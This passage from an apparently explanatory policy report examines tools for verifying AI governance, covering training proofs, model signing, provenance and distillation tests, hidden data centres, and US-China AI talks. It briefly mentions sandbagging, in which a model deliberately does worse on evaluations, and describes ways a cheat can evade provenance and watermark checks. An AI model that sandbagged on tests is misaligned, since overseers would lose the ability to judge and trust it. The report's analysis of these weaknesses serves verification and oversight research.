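| People with reason to install it and act | Partly | Partly |
| Repair after a failure | Yes | Partly |

Both methods score "partly" on the link to the facts because they tie the weights firmly to the inputs but can't reveal what the developer left out. Transcripts have had several years of attacks and repairs. Zero-knowledge proofs rest on stronger mathematics, but the software can still have errors. When Xia and colleagues tested a rewritten version of a well-known prover for inference, they found that changing the model's weights did not make the check fail, because the code never tied the weights to the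 claim. A government should therefore pay people to attack the software before accepting any proofs.

The simplest alternative is an auditor who reads the developer's logs and questions its staff. A transcript improves on this with little extra work, since the auditor can test the logs instead of just reading them. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the effort only if the auditor must not see the data or weights and neither side trusts a chip to do the checking.

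Customers who pay a cloud company for fine-tuning have good reason to want either method, because the company could otherwise skip part of the work unnoticed. Their demand could keep the tools in use without regulation. Frontier developers have no such customers for their main training runs, so a government would have to require the evidence.

Several of the systems above, including *VeriLoRA*, use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Engineers can update the proof software, but old proofs are harder to protect. Proofs that rely only on hashes should resist quantum computers better. In a test by Xia and colleagues on one block of a language model, a prover that used hashes was about a third faster than versions with elliptic curves, but its proofs were about seven times larger. A regulator planning to keep proofs for decades should accept the larger files.

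## Can a model's origin be proved?

A proof of training links one set of weights to its inputs. Someone who downloads a model, or uses one over the internet, still has to check whether it has those weights. Questions about a model's origin reduce to four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Tool | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the one the developer released | Signature and public log | Cryptographic |
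| The model answering requests is the one that passed an evaluation | Hash in the evaluation report, plus attestation or recomputation | Cryptographic, if the hardware is secure |
| This model descends from that one | Comparison of the two models' weights or answers | Statistical |
| This model was made from these data | Training transcript or proof | Cryptographic, but usually replaced by the developer's word |

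### Signing a released model

Developers share free models on hubs, websites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, pointed out that nothing on a hub showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. They were announcing signing software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works best with Sigstore, a signing service that keeps a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the two fit together:

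1. When training ends, the developer's software logs in to Sigstore with a company account.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a signing key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list.
4. The signature and certificate go into Sigstore's log, which returns an inclusion proof.
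5. The developer uploads the model together with the signature, certificate and proof.
6. A user's software hashes the files again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature, the log entry and the name of the account.

The last check in step 6 matters most. An intruder who swaps the weights on the hub can sign the new file, but only with an account they control. Software will reject that file only if it requires a signature from the developer's account rather than accepting any valid signature.

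The log guards against a dishonest employee who uses the company's real account to sign a doctored model. If someone at the company reads the log, they would see an entry they didn't expect, much as website owners do with Certificate Transparency. Neither the signature nor the log helps if the model was bad before anyone signed it. Google (2025) explicitly assumes that the training computers are trustworthy.

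Publishers have been the first to adopt model signing. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. But Nvidia instructs users to check the signature against a certificate from its website, which doesn't involve a log. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the OpenSSF format allows this because it accepts ordinary keys as well as Sigstore. Without a log, users lose the protection against insiders. Google and Kaggle built a version that signs models automatically at upload and logs every signature, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes it as an experiment and a prototype.

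Fewer people check model signatures than create them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models still have to set up the check by hand, although Red Hat, a software firm, now distributes a tool that does it automatically. Browser makers enforced the use of certificates, but no model hub yet refuses unsigned models.

### Compressed copies

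The original developer's signature often doesn't cover the file people run. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer digits to save memory. That person is seldom the original developer. They can sign the copy, but their signature shows only who published it, so a copy with a hidden backdoor can also have a valid signature.

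The remedy is to repeat the compression and compare hashes. Programmers already check ordinary software in a similar way, by rebuilding it. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, come out identical when someone rebuilds them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether the same was possible for the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. Of these, 198 contained usable files. Outsiders could get the original weights and other main inputs for 148 of them, but none of the 198 recorded the software settings needed to repeat the compression exactly.

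One of the missing settings concerns rounding. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. Small differences like this can change which compressed value the program stores.

The problem looks fixable. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common format from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a setting that gave the same result on every machine they tried and raised the model's prediction error by only 0.06%, though the most popular compression program doesn't use it by default.

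Accepting a near match would be easier but less safe. Liu and Tsai's statistical check detected tampering spread evenly through a file, but missed a small change aimed at one sensitive part of the model.

### Tying an evaluation to a set of weights

An evaluator who tests an open model can put the hash of its weights in a signed report, and anyone who downloads the model can compare. Users of a commercial service never see the weights, so the provider's machines have to supply the evidence. The tools described in earlier sections could do it like this:

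1. The developer hashes a list of everything that shapes the model's answers. The list includes the weights, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, the safety filters and the limit on how long the model may reason.
2. The evaluation runs in a trusted execution environment, which signs a report containing that hash, the hash of the test program and the score.
3. Once the service opens, the server sends each customer's software an attestation with the hash of what it has loaded and a fresh encryption key for the conversation.
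4. The customer's software compares the hash with the one in the report and encrypts its questions with that key.

Without the encryption key, the company could use a server running the claimed model to provide the attestation and a different model to answer the questions. Ordinary customers also need to run the check, because a company could give known inspectors special treatment.

Step 2 is the confidential safety test described earlier. The later steps depend on the same protection, and the company being checked usually controls the machines at that stage. The recomputation methods described earlier could replace the chip's report, but only if an auditor has access to the model.

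It is harder to decide how much a model may change before it needs a new evaluation. Developers update their services often. Compressing the weights hardly changes a model's behaviour, whereas a little extra training can remove its refusal to help with dangerous requests. Both produce a different hash, so comparing hashes can't show which change matters. A regulator could require tests of the exact version in service, which is simple but slow, or list the changes that developers may make without a new test.

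### Does one model descend from another?

A company may deny that it built its product on someone else's model. Investigators then have to look for traits inherited from that model, which provide only probabilistic evidence.

If they have both sets of weights, they can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, and later fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant keeps many of its ancestor's accidental patterns. A cheat can disguise them by rearranging the model without changing what it does. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2, multiplies the same input by 1 and then by 5, and adds the results:

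```
original:              2 x 3 + 5 x 1 = 11
order swapped:         5 x 1 + 2 x 3 = 11
3 doubled, 2 halved:   1 x 6 + 5 x 1 = 11
```

The stored numbers differ, but the combined effect is always 11. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) therefore compares these combined effects throughout the model, after subtracting a pattern that all trained models of this type share. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

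Their method separated every related pair from every unrelated one in two sets of small models, even after fine-tuning, compression or the removal of up to 70% of the weights. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated ones. But ten models are too few to establish a low error rate. With seven unrelated models for comparison, the method can guarantee only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. Thakur and Khoury's score also shows that two models are related, but not which came first. A public log of signed releases could help, since it would show which model was released first.

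Other weight tests have been less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning weakened two of them. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models and found that older tests identified models built on the same base but did not distinguish more loosely related models, such as a large and a small model from the same series, from unrelated ones.

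### Testing a model through its answers

Investigators often can't get a suspect model's weights, so they have to ask it questions. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for unusual mistakes that the suspect shares with the original model, the way a teacher checks whether pupils have copied. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they pick 40 on which the original firmly and consistently chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses. They put these questions to the suspect with the options in different orders and count how often it makes the original's mistakes.

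The researchers tried the test on 770 pairs from 56 public models. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 87.8% of related pairs, while four older methods caught 7–19%. Much of that gap came from how the questions were formatted. When every model received them as plain text, the best older method caught 82% and the new one 90%.

A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models is fine for checking one suspect but poor for searching a whole hub. If 100 of 10,000 models really descend from the original, the test would flag about 88 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models would be false positives. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the sole basis for enforcement. They also assumed that the suspect model's owner wasn't trying to evade it. Because the test's questions come from a public collection,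 an owner could train the model to answer them differently.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a different trait, the random order in which the original model saw its training examples. An unrelated model's text should have no connection with that order, so a clear connection is strong evidence of descent. The test works only if the original developer kept a record of the order, which is another reason to keep a training transcript.

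### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The student acquires the teacher's abilities but not its weights, so Thakur and Khoury's method gives it a score near zero. American AI companies accuse competitors of distilling their commercial models on a large scale.

A developer can watermark a teacher model's answers in advance by using a secret key to influence which of several suitable words the model picks. A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the key. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, which makes its own models, test for this trace in *Watermark Basins* (2026). They compare the suspect's answers with text that the teacher produced using the real key and each of 999 decoy keys. If the suspect never learned from the teacher, the real key has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of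 being the best match.

In tests on 1,200 students for each setting of the watermark, the method detected 45–79% of them at that strict threshold, compared with 1–29% for the best earlier method. The trace survived reinforcement learning, but after further training on unmarked text, the method detected only 1–16% of students, even with the threshold relaxed to 1% false positives. The trace was still in the weights, and a test with access to them and to the original training text found it in 82–100% of students. A cheat can also evade detection by diluting the marked text, since the method did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried the watermark.

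*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires an earlier version of the suspected model but no watermark. The method measures which teacher's writing the new version predicts better than the earlier one did. It identified the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers had trained themselves and all seven public models they tried.

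In those tests, the real teacher was always on the list of candidates. When the method had to detect whether any listed teacher had been used, it was right 83% of the time for new students but only 60% for previously unseen teachers, compared with 50% for guessing. It also failed completely on the public models when given only the teacher's final answers without the reasoning. Many companies hide their commercial models' reasoning, so the method is weakest for the companies that complain most about distillation.

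### Which data went into a model?

Most developers don't even state where their models came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that developers had named the base model for 29.6% of them and declared any training datasets for 7.1%.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants to extend signatures to records of this kind (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025). A signed list of datasets would show who made the declaration and stop them from quietly changing it later, which could help in court. It would not show that the list was complete. For stronger evidence, the developer has to keep a transcript or produce a proof during training, as described in the previous section, so nobody can add either to the models already on Hugging Face.

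### Would a blockchain help?

Several blockchain projects promise to make AI more open and accountable by recording models, data or computing jobs. Mafrur (2025) compared ten of them in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* and found that nine did all or most of their AI work off the blockchain. On SingularityNET, for example, a customer can find and pay for a translation service through the blockchain, but the model runs on the seller's server. The chain records the payment, but the customer has to trust the seller about which model did the translating. The tenth project, Cortex, runs models on its own chain but has few users.

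Mafrur's review is about tokens that people trade, so it is only indirect evidence about a blockchain built for auditors. But the same technical obstacle applies, because AI models need far more computation than a blockchain can handle. An audit record on a chain would still begin with someone's report of what happened off the chain.

A widely copied blockchain could still improve on a signed public log because it depends less on any one operator, who might show different entries to different people, refuse an entry or go out of business. But a log operator can get most of this benefit by sending the log's root to several independent organisations every day, or by writing it to an existing blockchain. Nobody would need to create a token or put the models on a chain. Two rival governments that couldn't agree on an operator could each run a log and exchange roots.

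### A comparison with labels on AI content

Companies have more experience marking what models produce. Under C2PA, an industry standard, an image or video carries a signed record of who made it and with what tools. The record is easily lost when a website processes the file or someone takes a screenshot. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. Watermarks are harder to lose because they are part of the content, but paraphrasing or heavy editing can remove them.

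The EU's AI Act requires providers of new generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form from 2 August 2026, and China has required labels since September 2025. Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, as Chang and colleagues note. California will go further by requiring large platforms to preserve and show such records from January 2027. Model signing needs a similar rule for hubs, because a signature gives no protection if the distributor drops or ignores it.

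### How the four claims score on the six tests

| Test | Released file | Evaluated model | Descent | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that matters to a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, in licence disputes | Yes |
| Sound link from record to fact | Yes | Partly | Partly | No, for a signed list |
| Trial against a cheat | Partly | Partly | Partly | No, for a signed list |
| Better than the simplest alternative | Yes | Yes, if the weights are secret | Yes, if the owner denies it | Partly |
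| People with reason to install it and act | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Repair after a failure | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Signing scores best partly because it involves the smallest claim. The simplest alternative, a hash on the developer's website, works well until someone breaks into the site. Signing is easy to repair because the signature is a separate file, so a developer can sign an old model again with a new key. But signing still needs a company willing to enforce it. Hugging Face could warn users about unsigned models and later hide those models, as Google phased in Chrome's requirements for certificate authorities.

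Companies that suspect copying will pay for tests of whether one model was derived from another, even without help from regulators. They have a reason to improve these tests, but also to exaggerate how accurate they are. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many existing tests rely on rule-of-thumb thresholds with no guaranteed error rate. A court could ask for a guaranteed error rate and for results on models whose history the tester didn't know.

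Developers have the least reason to document their training data, since an accurate list could expose them to copyright claims. A government that wants this evidence will have to require it before training starts.

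## Which problems can none of these tools solve?

A government could accept every tool described so far and still break an agreement in a secret data centre. The agreement might set a limit that no longer matches what AI can do, or require a test that misses the real danger. Even if inspectors caught a violation, the other governments might do nothing.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for limiting AI by international agreement or for checking such limits. It divides enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, ensuring every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, and finding the chips that are already elsewhere.

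The proposals focus mostly on data centres that inspectors already know about. Seven of the eight would send inspectors to these sites. Two of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human*, include no measure for finding hidden data centres.

Nobody knows where all the existing AI chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If 1% of those chips were in one secret building, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has individually identified hold only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources alone.

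Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The best clue is the cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the chip speed used earlier.

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Operations in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 10²⁵ |
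| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10²³ |

The MIRI draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month, and from above it would probably look like any other commercial building.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

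The 10 MW figure comes from a single study of a program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure applies only when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult.

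They are more optimistic about new chips because few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the special memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would need to search for it only when the agreement began.

The best response to hidden chips is to combine several kinds of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification. Their measures include satellite and aerial imagery, signals intelligence, interviews, whistleblower protections and tracking of chip production. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* also recommends combining tools, because each has weaknesses that another can cover.

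Suppose satellite pictures, sales records and whistleblowers each have a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site. If these chances are independent, the site has a 22% chance of escaping all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But a state could weaken all three at once by putting the chips on a military base, buying them through front companies and staffing the site with soldiers.

Inspectors can also use production records to estimate how many chips are missing, by subtracting the chips they have located and those that owners have destroyed from the number that factories made. Nuclear inspectors do the same with plutonium. In both cases the method becomes less useful as the total grows, because the same percentage error represents a larger amount. An error of 1% in 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough to fill twenty data centres of 10,000 each.

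Layered evidence could make a hidden site of 100,000 chips very risky to run, but it gives much less assurance that there is no hidden site of 1,000. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed a secret programme near the declared sites. Inspectors looking for secret AI sites could do the same, and the buildings would be far smaller than Iraq's.

### Computing limits that lose their meaning

The smallest hidden site that matters depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling as developers find more efficient ways to train. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years. About 310 chips could do that in 29 days, and a limit of 10²⁵ operations would no longer cover the training run.

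A limit on the main training run also does not cover later fine-tuning. Two of the eight proposals address fine-tuning separately. The MIRI draft would ban further training above 10²³ operations, and *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable. No limit on training stops a developer from giving a finished model more computing power for each answer.

Experts also disagree on where to set the limit. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a stated number of operations, but their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

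Governments can revise a limit as the technology changes. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10²⁵ operations and apply the same duties to a capable model below it. Two rival governments, however, would have to negotiate each revision, and every reduction would make violations harder to find and cover more harmless work. The MIRI draft would monitor training above 10²² operations, which two ordinary servers with 16 H100 chips between them could perform in about 18 days, so many university laboratories would need monitoring.

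Verifiers could also check something other than a total. Network taps and recomputation could show which jobs a data centre ran, and compute accounts could show how much of its capacity went to research. This information would still be useful if training became more efficient, but verifiers could get it only at declared sites.

Governments might also try to slow the search for more efficient training methods. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying restrictions such as research bans, and two of the eight proposals include monitoring where AI researchers work. A research ban would be even harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a new training method can fit in a few pages of text.

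The Oxford report assumes that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. It concludes that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. That follows from its assumptions, but inspectors are most likely to miss small data centres. A computing limit is still useful for deciding which projects deserve a closer look, but it is a poor definition of a dangerous model.

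### Rules that people can follow without being safe

Verification also can't make up for a badly chosen rule. After Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

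Suppose both armies recorded every AI-assisted strike in a signed log, with an officer's approval for each target. If the software proposed 600 targets in an hour and one officer approved them all, the officer would have six seconds for each. Every signature would be valid and a human would have taken part in every decision, but no one could tell from the log whether the officer had thought about any of them.

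AI weapons are also one of the hardest subjects to verify. The Oxford report rates detailed rules on them as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. Armies are unlikely to let a rival examine the software in their weapons.

Safety tests for civilian models raise a similar problem. An attested test could prove that a model refused 995 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but not that these were the right requests to try or that the five answers it gave were harmless. The Oxford report lists "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems in evaluating models. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that the most advanced models are exposing the limits of today's testing. If a testing procedure is weak, proof that a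 developer followed it could do harm by persuading the public that the model is safe.

However, reliable evidence about a procedure can help reveal that the procedure is bad. If a model is reported to have passed a required test and later causes serious harm, investigators need to know whether the developer skipped the test or the test missed the danger. A verified result rules out the first explanation, so the regulator can focus on improving the test. The EU did this after the Volkswagen scandal, when it added its road test. But this kind of learning usually begins only after something has gone wrong.

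No measurement can settle whether a rule is wise. Two governments might verify a pause in AI training perfectly and still disagree about whether it made the world safer or just gave a third country time to catch up.

### Someone has to respond

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the point where inspectors detect a violation, and leave the response to others. North Korea showed how much can go wrong after detection. The talks between the United States and China suggest that the two governments are still far from agreeing on how to respond to an AI violation.

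The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that more than two years then passed without official talks, although Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them.

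During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders agreed to use that term. But the Chinese government's English text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

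The omissions in both texts matter more than the difference in names. As Stan notes, the White House did not define an incident. Before the visit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but each government would still decide what counts as a threat. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also cover sharing methods for testing models. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

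The Shenzhen meeting did little to fill these gaps. Trump said that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) had reported that the new dialogue would meet by November, but by 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that it had met. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

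Many analysts had low expectations for the September visit. Shortly before it, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) appeared a week earlier, though its full title also includes advice not to count the two leaders out. Both parts of the title look right so far. The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which is more than they had done since 2024, but they have not agreed to limit anything.

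Enforcement is uncertain inside the United States too. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the voluntary accord with AI companies will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. An auditor who finds a company breaking a voluntary promise can report the violation but may have no power to stop it.

Technology can help with the response in two ways. Evidence that every government can check for itself, such as a broken seal or a signed record, is harder to dismiss than a secret intelligence report. Governments could also make part of the response automatic. A chip that needs a new licence every week would stop working after a violation if the licensing authority did nothing. But somebody would still have to decide to withhold the licence, and the operators of a hidden data centre would avoid chips with this control.

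An agreement could also set out the steps in advance, for example an explanation within two days, an inspection within a week, and the right to resume training if the other government turns the inspectors away. This costs almost nothing and needs no new technology, but both governments would have to say before a crisis how they would respond.

### Do working tools make agreements possible?

The Oxford report argues that verification can make agreements possible. In its example, new ways to verify missiles helped bring about the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, believes the U.S. and Chinese governments could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other.

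A simple game shows why this might work. Suppose two governments can each pause the training of stronger models or keep racing, and each scores the outcomes like this:

```
both pause               3 points each
both race                1 point each
one races, one pauses    4 points for racing, 0 for pausing
```

Each government scores higher by racing than by pausing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, though they would prefer to both pause and get 3 each.

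Now suppose that a tool catches secret racing with probability *p*, and that the other government responds by racing too, so the cheat gets only 1 point:

```
expected score from cheating = 4 x (1 - p) + 1 x p = 4 - 3p
```

Cheating then scores less than the 3 points from honest pausing whenever *p* is above one-third. With these numbers, even a fairly unreliable tool could make the agreement work.

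In the same game, cheating always scores 4 points if the other government never responds, however good the tool is. And a government that values a joint pause less than a race won't sign, even if the tool catches every violation. Some American officials seem to hold a similar view. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

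Sceptics therefore have a good case that verification research can substitute for a political decision. A government that doesn't want limits can fund research for years and say that the tools aren't ready. The current talks support this criticism because their modest aims hardly depend on new tools. The Oxford report describes the sharing of knowledge about AI risks as already verifiable, within political limits. The two governments have yet to define an incident, for reasons that aren't technical.

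The argument is weaker for a limit on AI training. According to the Oxford report, states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, and a government that wanted such a limit would have good reason to hesitate until it could verify compliance. Tools also take years to develop, and politicians can change their minds much faster, so early research is worthwhile as long as nobody treats it as progress towards the agreement itself.

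The table matches the main governance problems to the tools. It assumes that each tool works as intended, though many don't yet.

| Problem | Tools that help | Tools that help partly | Tools that do not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a report after filing it | Signed hash-linked log, or a blockchain at greater cost | Inspections | Delay checks |
| An operator files a false report | Inspections, recomputation | Attestation, current sensors | Logs, signatures and blockchains |
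| A registered chip leaves its licensed site | Delay checks, inspections | Export documents, returned chips | Proofs of training |
| A banned customer rents chips over the internet | None | Audits of cloud customers, searches for hidden owners | Delay checks |
| A declared data centre secretly trains a model | Network taps with recomputation | Current sensors, compute accounts | Delay checks, model signatures |
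| A developer misreports how it trained a model | Training transcripts, zero-knowledge proofs | Interviews with staff | Model signatures |
| A company serves a different model from the one it tested | Attestation tied to the test report | Tests of the model's answers | Proofs of training |
| A state runs a hidden data centre | None | Chip production records, satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Attestation, network taps, proofs of training |
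| A computing limit no longer matches what models can do | None | Records of each job, tests of finished models | Chip counts, delay checks |
| A dangerous model passes the required test | None | Attested tests, which rule out a skipped test | Model signatures, proofs of training |
| Governments ignore a proven violation | None | Evidence that all sides can check, licences that expire | All the others |
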